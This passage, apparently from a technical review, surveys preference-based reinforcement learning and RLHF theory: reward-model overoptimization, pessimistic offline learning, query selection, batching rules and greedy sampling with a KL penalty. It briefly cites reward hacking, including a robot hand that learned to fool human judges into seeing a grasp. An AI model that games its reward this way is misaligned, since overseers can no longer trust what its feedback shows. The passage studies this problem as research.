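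More comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't change the true reward, but collecting four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A KL penalty like InstructGPT's didn't improve the true reward the model reached at a given distance from the original model. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on the settings.

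Methods such as DPO, which don't fit a separate reward model, are also vulnerable to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods' results, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the best achievable reward depends on the number of comparisons, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. A reward model with 70 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and the smaller reward models had between 0.6 and 4 billion. For each of 128 new prompts, the researchers generated 8,192 responses from the original language model and used a small reward model to choose among them. They varied how many responses it could choose from and recorded the highest true reward.

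This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in M, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent.

Their theory explains this slow growth by treating training as a search for the best response. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the learner has no information about any others, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The best of n draws from a bell curve is on average about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so the gain can't exceed about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. Picking the best of n responses also produces a KL divergence of about log n from the original model. A developer with M comparisons should therefore limit the language model's KL divergence to about log M.

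The theory assumes that the responses' qualities are unrelated, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise from one response to another, but the formula still explained between 95 and 99 per cent of the variation in the results. However, for the smallest reward model, a formula with log M instead of √(log M) fitted almost as well. The experiments used no human labels and trained no policy with reinforcement learning. They measure how slowly the benefit of a fixed dataset increases with its size, but not how much fresh comparisons would add.

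Neither study can detect the judges' own mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Judges comparing new videos filmed from the same angle would probably have favoured the same trick.

### When a fixed dataset is enough

In offline PbRL, an algorithm learns from comparisons that someone has already collected. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao gave the first bounds for the usual procedure in 2023, according to Aouad and colleagues. They showed that the fitted reward converges to the true one if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. But a policy that just maximises the fitted reward can fail, while a pessimistic one succeeds if the data have enough coverage.

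A pessimistic algorithm ranks each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data. This is the opposite of the optimistic approach in *Dueling RL*, and it makes sense when the algorithm can't collect more feedback on an uncertain policy. Suppose the data contain many comparisons of the kitchen robot's usual route and almost none of a shortcut behind the fridge. The estimated value of the usual route is 2.0, give or take 0.2, and that of the shortcut is 2.5, give or take 3. Maximising the estimated value would select the shortcut, which could be worth −0.5, while a pessimistic algorithm would select the usual route, which is worth at least 1.8.

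A short calculation shows how much coverage each approach needs. Write u(π) for the uncertainty about the value of policy π, π* for the best policy, and π̂ for the one that the algorithm picks. As long as every true value lies within its range,

- plain maximisation loses at most u(π*) + u(π̂)
- pessimism loses at most 2u(π*).

The first bound is useful only if the data also cover the policy that the algorithm picks, which could be one that nobody has recorded. The second requires them to cover only the best policy, π*. The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*, so the pessimistic robot does at most 0.4 worse than it would on its usual route. It might still do much worse than it would on the shortcut, whose true value could be as high as 5.5.

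These results are consistent with the Pong experiment. The early comparisons covered almost none of what a winning player does, so u(π*) was very large and both bounds were weak. Pessimism would not have helped either. In the example above, the reward model correctly scores an endless rally at 0 but wrongly gives nothing for winning a point, and a pessimistic algorithm would only lower the score for winning.

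Feedback can stop early if the first comparisons cover the behaviour of a good policy. REGIME explores to get this coverage, and InstructGPT gets at least some of it from a model trained on human demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues' agents had neither source of coverage, so people could compare skilled behaviour only after earlier feedback had helped the agents improve.

Pessimism is harder to apply to a neural network because nobody can calculate its uncertainty exactly. One approximation is to train several reward models and distrust responses that they score differently. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which this reduced over-optimisation, though according to the title of one, such ensembles don't eliminate it.

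### Asking about what the agent does now

Even when feedback continues, it has little effect on what the agent learns next if the questions are about things the agent no longer does. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that many methods can end up asking such questions because they choose questions to improve the reward model as a whole.

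One experiment demonstrated the problem with an agent that had to cross a square to reach a goal. The agent was trained with PEBBLE, which was limited to eight questions about recorded clips. When PEBBLE selected clips at random, or selected those for which the predictions of several reward models differed most, the clips tended to show places that the current policy rarely visited. The agent learned much better when PEBBLE selected only recent clips.

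QPA, a method by Hu and colleagues, makes three changes to PEBBLE. It draws questions from the agent's latest runs, usually the last ten. It also takes half of the steps the agent learns from from these runs, so the agent practises more where the reward model has just improved. To get more training examples from each answer, it cuts each pair of clips into 20 pairs of shorter clips with the same label.

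With 100 answers from a program on the Walker task, QPA scored 803 on average, compared with 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for an agent trained on the true reward. The first change, to which clips the method asks about, considerably improved PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks even without the other changes. The evidence is weaker for the robot arm. QPA opened a drawer in 65 per cent of attempts and PEBBLE in 58 per cent, but the standard deviations were over 40 percentage points. In a small test with 100 human answers on the Cheetah task, QPA again did better than PEBBLE.

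Hu and colleagues give a simple bound to explain why recent behaviour matters. If the reward model's average error is ε on the steps that the current policy takes, its errors add at most

ε / (1 − γ)

to the average error in that policy's estimated value, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, an average error of 0.01 per step adds at most 1. Errors in places the policy never goes don't appear in the formula at all. But the bound covers only the current policy, so it can't show whether a very different one would be better.

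Hu and colleagues found that QPA did worse when even 20 per cent of the questions came from the agent's whole memory. This seems to conflict with REGIME, which tries to cover every policy before anyone answers a question. The difference may lie in how far an answer generalises. If the return is a weighted sum of known features, comparing two clumsy runs helps to estimate the weight on spills, which is the same for every policy. A neural network has to learn its own features, and a comparison of two robots twitching on the floor may teach it very little about walking. With only 100 answers, exploring everything in advance would probably waste most of them.

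Asking only about recent behaviour also has a risk. If the agent never tries the shortcut behind the fridge, no question will include it. QPA relies on its learning algorithm, SAC, to keep the agent trying new things, and it did worse when Hu and colleagues removed the part of SAC that rewards varied actions. So the agent still has to explore widely, but people don't have to judge everything it tries.

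In the same experiments, QPA at first learned faster on the four-legged Quadruped than an agent trained on the true reward, but its progress stalled later in training, after the questions had stopped. When the researchers let the questions continue to the end, QPA often learned faster than that agent and got a higher final score on the Quadruped's running task. They also gave it more answers in total, so the timing of the questions may not account for the whole improvement.

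### Repeated rounds for language models

Developers of language models can keep feedback current as the policy changes by repeating InstructGPT's ranking and PPO stages, each time with responses from the latest model. Gao and colleagues recommend collecting new feedback periodically to limit over-optimisation, citing 2022 work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic.

Their formula gives an estimate of the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, the final true reward increases by

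β d log k.

With the invented values used earlier, one round would reach a reward of 1.8, two rounds covering the same total distance would reach 3.0, and four would reach 4.3. More rounds reduce the damage from moving to unfamiliar responses, but not the waste from random errors, which is part of α.

Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. It also assumes that α and β stay the same, so each new reward model has to be as accurate as the first. If that takes as many new labels each time, four rounds need four times as many as one. The prediction therefore doesn't show that splitting a fixed number of labels into rounds would help.

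Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how companies collect preferences in batches. A contract with a data company might last six weeks, with a new batch each week, and a small contract costs about $500,000. The developers use the first weeks to adjust the instructions and hope that the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, and Anthropic also trained early versions of Claude in several rounds.

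The companies that provide human feedback schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, so a developer can't simply postpone a batch of comparisons until a better model is ready. If training falls behind, people may compare responses from a model that the developers don't trust. Such delays are one reason feedback meant to keep up with the model can lag behind it.

Lambert writes that preference data should come from the model being trained or a close relative, because different models write in different ways, but he adds that the need for such data is not well documented. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data along with its collection methods, so outsiders can't check how often current models get new human feedback.

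Guo and colleagues' comparison of online and ordinary DPO supports collecting fresh preferences during training, but it changed the judge as well as the timing of the feedback. A cleaner test would give two systems the same judge, learning algorithm and number of preference judgments, but collect judgments on the latest responses for only one of them.

### Starting with recorded comparisons

A developer who already has a large set of comparisons can start from it and ask new questions only where it falls short. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025; presented at AISTATS 2026) presents an algorithm for this, called PSPL.

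PSPL works much like Novoseller's posterior sampling, but it first fits its probability distributions to the recorded comparisons. This narrows the distributions before the first question, so the robot doesn't waste early runs on policies already known to be poor.

PSPL also uses two numbers to account for the competence of whoever judged the recorded runs. The first, β, measures how consistently the judge picks the run they consider better (at zero, they choose at random). The second, λ, measures how closely the judge's idea of a good run matches the true reward. A visitor who consistently picks the faster run when the owner cares about spills has a high β but a low λ. If PSPL treated the visitor's answers as the owner's, a thousand of them would lead it to assign high probability to the wrong goal.

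Agnihotri and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the final policy is than the best one. The bound shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of new rounds, and exponentially with the number of recorded comparisons. The exponential rate looks too good, since with a judge who errs 20 per cent of the time, increasing the recorded comparisons from 20 to 100 makes the bound about 170 times smaller. The researchers say poor coverage would weaken the result, but their formula has no term for how often the data include each state and action. It would give much the same figure for a hundred varied runs as for a hundred runs by a robot stuck at the door, which is hard to reconcile with the need for coverage in offline learning.

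In tests on two small simulated problems, PSPL did better than the *Dueling RL* algorithm, which had no access to the recorded comparisons, and Novoseller's algorithm, which did. PSPL's results improved with more recorded data and with more competent judges. PSPL also did better than DPO and a similar method, IPO, both of which learned only from recorded comparisons. Agnihotri and colleagues take this as evidence that new feedback is necessary to find the best policy, though the algorithms differ in more than the timing of their feedback.

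PSPL still needs a preference question answered after every pair of runs, so a good starting dataset can shorten the wait for answers but not eliminate it. Agnihotri and colleagues write that choosing questions during training is infeasible in practice because developers usually collect preferences in fixed batches.

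## Can an algorithm ask less often while it learns?

PSPL asks the judge a question after every pair of runs, even when earlier answers already make clear how the two compare. An algorithm could save the judge's time by asking fewer questions, or by asking the same number in fewer sessions, but doing one may not achieve the other. Fifty questions scattered over a month would keep a judge on call the whole time, while PEBBLE asked its 1,400 questions about the Walker in ten sessions.

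### Asking only when plausible rewards disagree

Wu and Sun's algorithm runs two policies in each round, but it asks the judge to compare the runs only if the difference in their returns is still uncertain. To check this, it draws random reward weights from a bell curve around the fitted ones, much as it does to choose its policies. Each draw gives an estimate of how much better one run is than the other, and the algorithm calculates the average gap between two such estimates. If the average gap exceeds a threshold ε, it asks the judge. Otherwise it continues without a label.

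Suppose two of the kitchen robot's runs differ by a single spill, and the threshold is 0.2. Early on, one draw might put the penalty for a spill at 0.6 and another at 1.5, a gap of 0.9. If other draws differ as much, the program asks. After many answers, the draws might be 0.95 and 1.05, a gap of only 0.1, so the program skips the question.

For a bell curve, the average gap is

(2/√π) σ √(xᵀV⁻¹x),

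where σ sets the width of the curve and x is the difference between the features of the two runs. The square root is *Dueling RL*'s measure of uncertainty, except that V covers only the pairs that people have judged. The squared uncertainties of the judged pairs can add up only to a limited total, and each question uses up at least an amount proportional to ε². The questions therefore have to stop eventually, and halving ε allows about four times as many.

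The full bound on the number of questions grows as d⁴(κ + B²)²/ε², where d is the number of features and B limits the length of the weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, it doesn't grow with the number of rounds. With ten features, κ = 5, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula still gives 36 million questions, so a saving is guaranteed only over more rounds than that.

The rule can also trigger questions with predictable answers, because it depends on the size of the difference in return and not on which run would win. If one draw puts a run ahead by 8 and another puts the same run ahead by 12, the program asks. Nearly every judge would pick that run in either case, so the answer would hardly help to tell 8 from 12.

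Random draws make this practical to compute. Many earlier methods for choosing questions keep track of every reward function that fits the data, which is usually intractable. A computer can instead quickly draw a few hundred sets of weights and average the gaps. Random draws also mean the program doesn't have to search for the most uncertain pair of policies.

Wu and Sun's second algorithm applies the same rule to more general reward models. Exact draws are hard to compute for these models, but Wu and Sun note that earlier work has approximated them by bootstrapping, or training several models on different random samples of the data. Christiano and colleagues trained their three reward models this way, but used the models' disagreements only to choose which pairs would fill a fixed quota of questions. Wu and Sun's rule also determines whether to ask at all.

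### What a skipped question costs

Skipping questions leaves some uncertainty about the reward, which adds up to εT√d to the regret bound over T rounds. A higher threshold therefore saves questions but allows more regret. Wu and Sun describe the trade-off by setting ε to T^(−β), with β between 0 and 1/2. If we ignore everything except T, regret grows as T^(1−β) and the number of questions as T^(2β). For a million rounds, this gives:

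| β | Threshold ε | Total regret | Average loss per round | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.032 | 32,000 | 0.032 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

No algorithm can improve on these powers of T in the worst case. Sekhari and colleagues proved in 2023 that if an algorithm guarantees regret of order T^(1−β), then on some problem it must ask on the order of T^(2β) questions. They proved this for dueling bandits, a special case of PbRL. An algorithm with the slowest possible growth in regret, √T, must therefore ask in a constant fraction of rounds on some problems.

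The trade-off is less severe if a developer can accept a small average loss. In every row of the table, the number of questions is about 1 divided by the square of the average loss, so an average loss of 0.032 requires about a thousand answers whether the robot runs for a million rounds or a billion.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

Most reinforcement learning algorithms expect numerical rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, keep such an algorithm unchanged and put an interface between it and the people. The interface begins with a list of possible reward functions and one run of a random policy, which serves as a reference. Whenever the learning algorithm needs the reward for a run, the interface works as follows:

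1. It calculates how much better the run is than the reference under each reward function still on the list.
2. If the results nearly agree, it returns one of them without asking anyone.
3. If they don't, people compare the run with the reference many times, and the interface converts the share of wins into a difference in return.
4. It then removes the reward functions that don't fit the answers.

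Suppose the robot delivers the water with one spill, and under the possible reward functions this run's return is anywhere from 1 to 4 higher than the reference run's. The interface requests a hundred comparisons, and the new run wins 88. Under the Bradley–Terry model the difference is ln(88/12), or about 2, so the learning algorithm receives a reward of 2. When the robot later makes a similar run, the remaining reward functions might all put the difference between 1.9 and 2.1, so nobody has to judge it. Measuring every run against the same reference shifts all the returns by the same amount, which doesn't change the best policy.

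Wang and colleagues prove that the learning algorithm needs no more runs than it would with true rewards, as long as it can tolerate small errors in them. The interface asks about at most D different runs, where D is the eluder dimension of the possible rewards (roughly the number of features, if the reward is a weighted sum). The total number of questions grows as

D²κ²/g²,

where g is the error that the learning algorithm can tolerate.

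Whether this saves anything depends on how simple the reward is. Suppose a kitchen has 100 states, four actions, a horizon of ten and a κ of 5, and people compare single steps. A standard algorithm needs about 400,000/ε² runs and tolerates errors of about ε/10, where ε is now the permitted loss of the final policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of two features, the interface needs about 10,000/ε² answers, or one for every 40 runs. If each state-action pair has its own unrelated reward, D is 400 and the formula gives 400 million/ε² answers, a thousand for every run.

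The interface also asks people the same question many times. With a D of 10, a κ of 5 and a permitted error of 0.05, the formula gives roughly half a million comparisons per run, ignoring constants. One person would just repeat the same answer, so this would take an enormous crowd whose mistakes were independent. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their extension to rankings. In theory, one person could answer many questions at once by ranking several copies of the same two runs, but they doubt that anyone would judge the copies independently.

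The fixed reference is also a problem, because comparisons with a weak one become less informative as the policy improves. Chen and colleagues found this with language models.

### Are preferences harder to learn from than rewards?

Wang and colleagues' theorem implies that, under their assumptions, learning from preferences takes no more experience of the environment than learning from rewards, though it requires extra work from the people who answer the algorithm's questions. But the theorem assumes that the algorithm knows the curve relating differences in return to the probability of being preferred. If the algorithm doesn't know this curve, even unlimited comparisons may not identify the best policy.

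Their example can be retold with the kitchen robot. Suppose people prefer a clean delivery to a late one 70 per cent of the time, a late one to a spilled one 80 per cent of the time, and a clean one to a spilled one 90.3 per cent of the time. A fast route gives a clean delivery with probability 0.61 and a spilled one otherwise, and a slow route always gives a late delivery. The Bradley–Terry model fits these percentages with values of 0.85, 0 and −1.39 for clean, late and spilled. The fast route is then worth about −0.02, so the slow one is better. Another curve fits the same percentages with values of 0.2, 0 and −0.3, which makes the fast route worth 0.005, so the fast one is better. Numerical rewards would settle the matter. (The paper prints the probabilities 0.61 and 0.39 the other way round, which would make the slow route better under both curves.)

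A judge who never makes mistakes causes the same difficulty. Such a judge always prefers clean to late and late to spilled, which reveals the order of the three outcomes but not how much better one is than another.

The theorem also requires a reward function that explains people's choices, and no reward function can explain a cycle like the one in the earlier example of three letters. For such cases, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, a policy, possibly random, that wins at least half the time against any other. In the letters example, this policy picks each letter a third of the time. They find such a policy by having two copies of a learning algorithm compete and using a comparison of their results as the reward. When the choice depends only on how the runs end, standard algorithms can do this efficiently, but the method needs a new comparison in every episode, so it no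 longer reduces the number of questions.

### Many updates for each batch of answers

InstructGPT used PPO, a policy-gradient method, which repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises its expected reward. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for a policy-gradient method that also collects feedback as it explores.

Their algorithm works in N phases. In each phase, people compare a batch of runs from the policies found so far with runs from a fixed baseline policy. The algorithm fits a reward model to these comparisons, then updates the policy T times without more feedback. During these updates, the agent earns a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, so the next batch can include behaviour missing from earlier ones. Feedback is active in that exploration determines which runs people see, but the algorithm doesn't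 skip comparisons with predictable answers.

Du and colleagues estimate that the algorithm asks about 1/T as many questions as it takes samples from the environment, where T is the number of updates per phase. With 100 updates per phase, that is about 1 per cent. They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF needs so little feedback. Christiano and colleagues' contractors, for example, saw less than 1 per cent of an Atari agent's experience.

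Asking about a small share of runs can still mean asking a lot of questions. Du and colleagues tested the method on a problem with 22 states and five actions, using 30 phases of 2,500 comparisons each. With 100 updates per phase, the 75,000 comparisons amount to about 0.5 per cent of the 15 million runs. At four seconds each, a person would need about 83 hours to answer them. The part of the error bound that comes from learning the reward shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per phase, so halving that part requires sixteen times as many comparisons.

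Unlike most of the guarantees so far, this one has a version for neural networks, but only those with two layers, one of which stays fixed. The bound includes an error that shrinks with the sixteenth root of the network's width. Halving that error would take a network 65,536 times as wide, so the result is far from applying to the networks developers use.

### Does choosing the questions help?

The proofs limit the number of questions in the worst case, but only experiments can show whether choosing questions carefully beats picking them at random, and the results are mixed. On Cartpole, the method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues needed far fewer answers when it selected its questions. Wu and Sun cite 2023 work by Lightman and colleagues in which active selection reduced the number of questions and improved the reward model. But when Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs on which their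 three reward models disagreed most, the agent did worse on some tasks than with random pairs. One possible reason is the mismatch Hu and colleagues found, in which models disagree most about behaviour the agent has already abandoned.

A program can also choose when to ask. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube. The supervisor's answers were corrective actions, not comparisons. Their method, SPARQ, asked for help only when the robot's progress stalled or reversed:

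| When the robot asked | Successful attempts | Share of the question budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% |

SPARQ halved the number of questions compared with always asking, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H think the task was so simple that help was useful at almost any moment. They report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking, and they expect a larger advantage on harder tasks, which they didn't test.

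### Waiting until the information has doubled

A rule that skips questions still leaves the judge on call, since the next question could come at any time. To reduce the number of sessions, a program has to let questions accumulate without falling too far behind what it could have learned. Researchers worked out how long a program can wait in linear bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks an option with known features and receives a weighted sum of those features, plus noise, as its reward. According to *A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues introduced a rule in 2011 under which the learner changes its policy only when the determinant of V has doubled since the last change.

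Here V adds up xxᵀ for the features x of the chosen options, starting from λ times the identity matrix. A new observation changes the determinant by a simple factor:

det(V + xxᵀ) = det(V) × (1 + xᵀV⁻¹x).

The last term is the squared uncertainty about the option, so an observation raises the determinant a lot if its direction is unfamiliar and very little if it repeats earlier observations.

With d features, the determinant starts at λᵈ. If no feature vector is longer than R, then after T rounds it is at most (λ + TR²/d)ᵈ, a limit it reaches only when the information is spread evenly over all directions. Dividing the second number by the first and counting the doublings gives

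number of changes ≤ d log₂(1 + TR²/(λd)).

For ten features, 10,000 rounds and R²/λ = 1, this is 10 × log₂(1,001), or about 100 changes. With a single feature and observations of length 1, V doubles after rounds 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, which gives only 13 changes in 10,000 rounds.

Waiting raises the regret bound by a factor of only about √2. Until the determinant of V has doubled, the squared uncertainty about any option under the old V is at most twice what it would be under the new one, so the uncertainty itself is at most √2 times as large. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) applies the rule to ordinary reinforcement learning with numerical rewards.

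Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that it also works for preferences. In their version, x is the difference between the features of two runs. The program can calculate the determinant from the runs alone, so it knows when to call people in without having any new answers. It stores pairs until the determinant has grown by a factor of 1 + C, then gets a whole batch of answers and refits the reward. The regret bound grows as

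√((1 + C)κd³T),

up to logarithmic factors. With C = 1, this is the doubling rule, and the example above again gives at most about 100 sessions. If the program waits for a tenfold increase instead, 30 sessions are enough, but the regret bound is about 2.2 times as high. Features that add up over a run can also make x longer. If x were ten times as long and λ stayed the same, the limit for doubling would rise from 100 sessions to 166.

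The rule reduces the number of sessions but not, in the worst case, the number of questions. A judge might still answer 10,000 questions, but at four seconds per answer they would fit into 100 sessions averaging under seven minutes each, instead of requiring the judge to wait for the program 10,000 times. The rule saves less computation. In the bandit version, the policy stays the same between changes, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' program still trains a new policy in every round.

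Wang and colleagues' interface collects its answers in a limited number of batches, and researchers had already studied batches for dueling bandits in 2022. So Schlaginhaufen and colleagues seem to go too far in believing that theirs is the first online method to let people answer preference questions in parallel, even for dueling bandits. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) proves regret bounds for a learner that must choose a whole batch of comparisons before seeing any of the results. With T comparisons in B batches, the bound contains a factor of T^(1/B). For 10,000 comparisons, this is 100 with two batches, 10 with four and about 2.5 with ten. A lower bound contains the same factor divided by B², so any learner has much higher regret with only two or three batches. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) gets close to the best possible long-run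 regret with a number of batches that grows only as log T. These learners choose from a fixed set of options, though, and don't have to explore an environment.

The doubling rule also needs a fixed list of features, because V adds up differences in those features. When a program refits a neural reward model, the model's learned features change too, so the old V no longer measures how much the model has learned. PEBBLE avoids this problem by holding a session every 20,000 steps on the Walker, however much the robot's behaviour has changed, but no proof limits how much performance is lost by waiting that long.

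## Does recent theory justify the simpler methods used for language models?

Most provable algorithms so far explore deliberately, for example by using optimistic value estimates for policies they haven't tested much. Language model developers usually use a simpler method, training on the fitted reward as it is. Papers from 2025 and 2026 prove that this can also be efficient, largely because the KL penalty in training keeps the model's responses varied.

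### One response and a penalty

Theorists, including Chen and colleagues, usually treat a language model's whole response to a prompt as a single choice, so an algorithm doesn't have to learn which state follows each action.

The objective includes a KL penalty like InstructGPT's, which charges the model for moving away from a reference model. Call the reference model π₀ and the policy in training π. For each prompt, the aim is to maximise

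average reward of π's responses − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y from π.

A short calculation gives the best policy. Since the reward r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the objective is the same as

−β × the average of log( π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ).

The products π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each of them by their sum, Z, turns them into a policy:

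π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So π* is the best policy, and any other policy π has an objective value lower by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*).

Suppose the reference model writes a good response (reward 1) and a bad one (reward 0) equally often. With β = 1, π* weights them e to 1, so it writes the bad response 27 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the weights are e¹⁰ to 1, and it writes the bad response about once in 22,000 times. The bad response keeps some probability for any positive β, whereas without the penalty the best policy would always write the good one.

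This leftover probability helps to correct mistakes. Suppose a few unlucky answers lead the algorithm to estimate the rewards the wrong way round, with 0 for the good response and 1 for the bad one. Without a penalty, an algorithm that relied on these estimates would write only the bad response and get no further evidence about the good one. Optimism is one way to prevent this, and the penalty is another. With β = 1, the algorithm still writes the good response 27 per cent of the time, and new comparisons soon reveal the error.

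### Greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, turned this observation into a proof. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a prompt and gets one response from the current policy and one from the reference model.
2. A judge picks the better response.
3. The program fits a reward model to all the answers so far.
4. It puts the fitted reward into the formula for π*, which gives the next policy.

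"Greedy" here means the program uses the fitted reward as it is, with no bonus for uncertainty. The policy still picks responses at random, with the probabilities the formula gives.

Wu and colleagues measure regret against π*, with the KL penalty included. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, the regret after T rounds grows only as log T times the eluder dimension of the possible rewards, which can itself grow slowly with T. The number of comparisons the algorithm needs to get within ε of π* grows as 1/ε. Many earlier guarantees have rates of √T and 1/ε² instead.

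Learning is faster because, with the penalty, small errors in the estimated reward cause very little loss. In the example with two responses and β = 1, the true gap in reward is 1. If the program estimates the gap as 0.8, the policy produces the good response 69 per cent of the time instead of 73, a loss of about 0.004. An estimate of 0.9 loses about 0.001, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. The error after n answers is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so the loss is proportional to 1/n. The total loss over T rounds therefore grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which is about log T. Between 10,000 rounds and a million, log T rises by half, while √T rises tenfold.

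Zhao and colleagues had already proved logarithmic regret for the Bradley–Terry model, but with an optimistic algorithm. Greedy sampling avoids the heavy computation that optimism usually requires.

The result also covers general preferences, including cycles that no reward function could represent. The target is then a KL-regularized von Neumann winner, which is the equilibrium of a game between two copies of the model that are both penalized for moving away from the reference model. Regret measures how much worse the learned policy does against its toughest opponent than the equilibrium policy would. It again grows logarithmically, whereas the best earlier result for this setting implied √T growth.

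In simulations with six possible responses and β = 1, greedy sampling learned at about the same rate as optimistic methods, though its total regret was slightly higher.

### Optimistic rules that learn too slowly

Optimism can even hurt performance. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) constructs problems on which some optimistic algorithms keep losing reward for a very long time.

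The first problem concerns an algorithm called VPO. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so VPO measures rewards relative to a fixed calibration policy. It favours reward models under which its own policy earns much more reward than the calibration policy. It then samples two responses from its own policy and gets feedback on which is better.

Suppose there are three possible responses, a good one with a reward of 1 and two bad ones with a reward of 0. VPO starts by generating all three equally often, while the calibration policy generates the good one more than half the time. With probability 4/9, the first comparison doesn't include the good response, so there is no data on it. The most optimistic estimate is then that the good response is worth 0 and a bad one is worth the maximum, r_max, because VPO's policy would easily beat the calibration policy if that were true. VPO therefore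 generates almost nothing but bad responses, and the judge's answers show only how the bad responses compare with each other.

If r_max/β is 10, VPO now produces the good response less than once in 22,000 tries. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 0.16, it loses at least 0.5 in every round from the second until round e^(r_max/β)/2, which is about 11,000. If r_max/β is 50, these losses continue for more than 10²¹ rounds.

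One fix is to take one of the two responses from the reference model, as the algorithms XPO and SELM do according to Li and Yan, but this works badly if the reference model is poor. Suppose it nearly always writes a response with a reward of 0, and writes each of two better responses, with rewards of 10 and 8, once in 1,000 times. Both better responses nearly always beat the one with a reward of 0, so the comparisons hardly show which of the two is better. Chen and colleagues found the same difficulty with weak opponents.

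The proven loss in this second problem is modest. With probability at least 1/64, the algorithm loses at least 0.01 in each of the 1,000 rounds after the first, or about 10 in total, which is the value of a single best response. The losses last longer when the reference model is worse, up to e^(r_max)/2 rounds.

Li and Yan's own algorithm is also optimistic, but it compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The opponent therefore improves along with the learner. The algorithm's regret, measured against π*, grows as

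M^β T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

multiplied by a polynomial in r_max and the number of possible responses. M limits how much more often the reference model may write a response that people clearly dislike than one they clearly prefer. With β = 0.02, even an M of a million adds only a factor of 1.3, and the regret grows as about T^0.505. With β = 1, it grows as T^(2/3). This is slower learning in the long run than a logarithm, but no factor is exponential in r_max/β. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential always has this price.

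The proof covers a fixed list of responses and doesn't account for prompts. A model that can write any of 50,000 tokens in each of 100 positions has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, so a bound that is polynomial in the number of responses is useless unless someone extends it to rewards that generalise from one response to another.

### How both results can be true

A greedy program also samples one response from the reference model, and it would probably fail on Li and Yan's second problem too. If both better responses win every comparison, the most likely rewards are the maximum for both, so the program has no basis for favouring either one. This wouldn't contradict Wu and colleagues' bound, because the problem requires a reward range of at least 2 and they assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. A wider range would make the constant in their bound much larger.

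A logarithmic bound with a large constant allows heavy losses early on. Wu and colleagues give this constant as e^(1/β) in their main text, but the proofs in their appendix give e^(2/β) for the Bradley–Terry model and e^(9/β) for general preferences. With β = 0.1, e^(2/β) is about 485 million, so an algorithm could lose 0.5 in each of 11,000 rounds and still be far below such a bound.

Greedy sampling does better than VPO on the problem with one good and two bad responses because it draws its second response from the reference model. That model produces the good response a third of the time, so the chance of missing it ten rounds in a row is under 2 per cent. In both papers, then, how an algorithm picks the second response in each comparison can matter more than whether the algorithm is optimistic.

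### Other penalties and preferences that form cycles

Wu and colleagues' proof depends on the formula for π*, which is specific to the KL penalty. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, show that fast learning is possible with any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as much as some parabola. This curvature is enough to make the loss proportional to the square of the estimation error.

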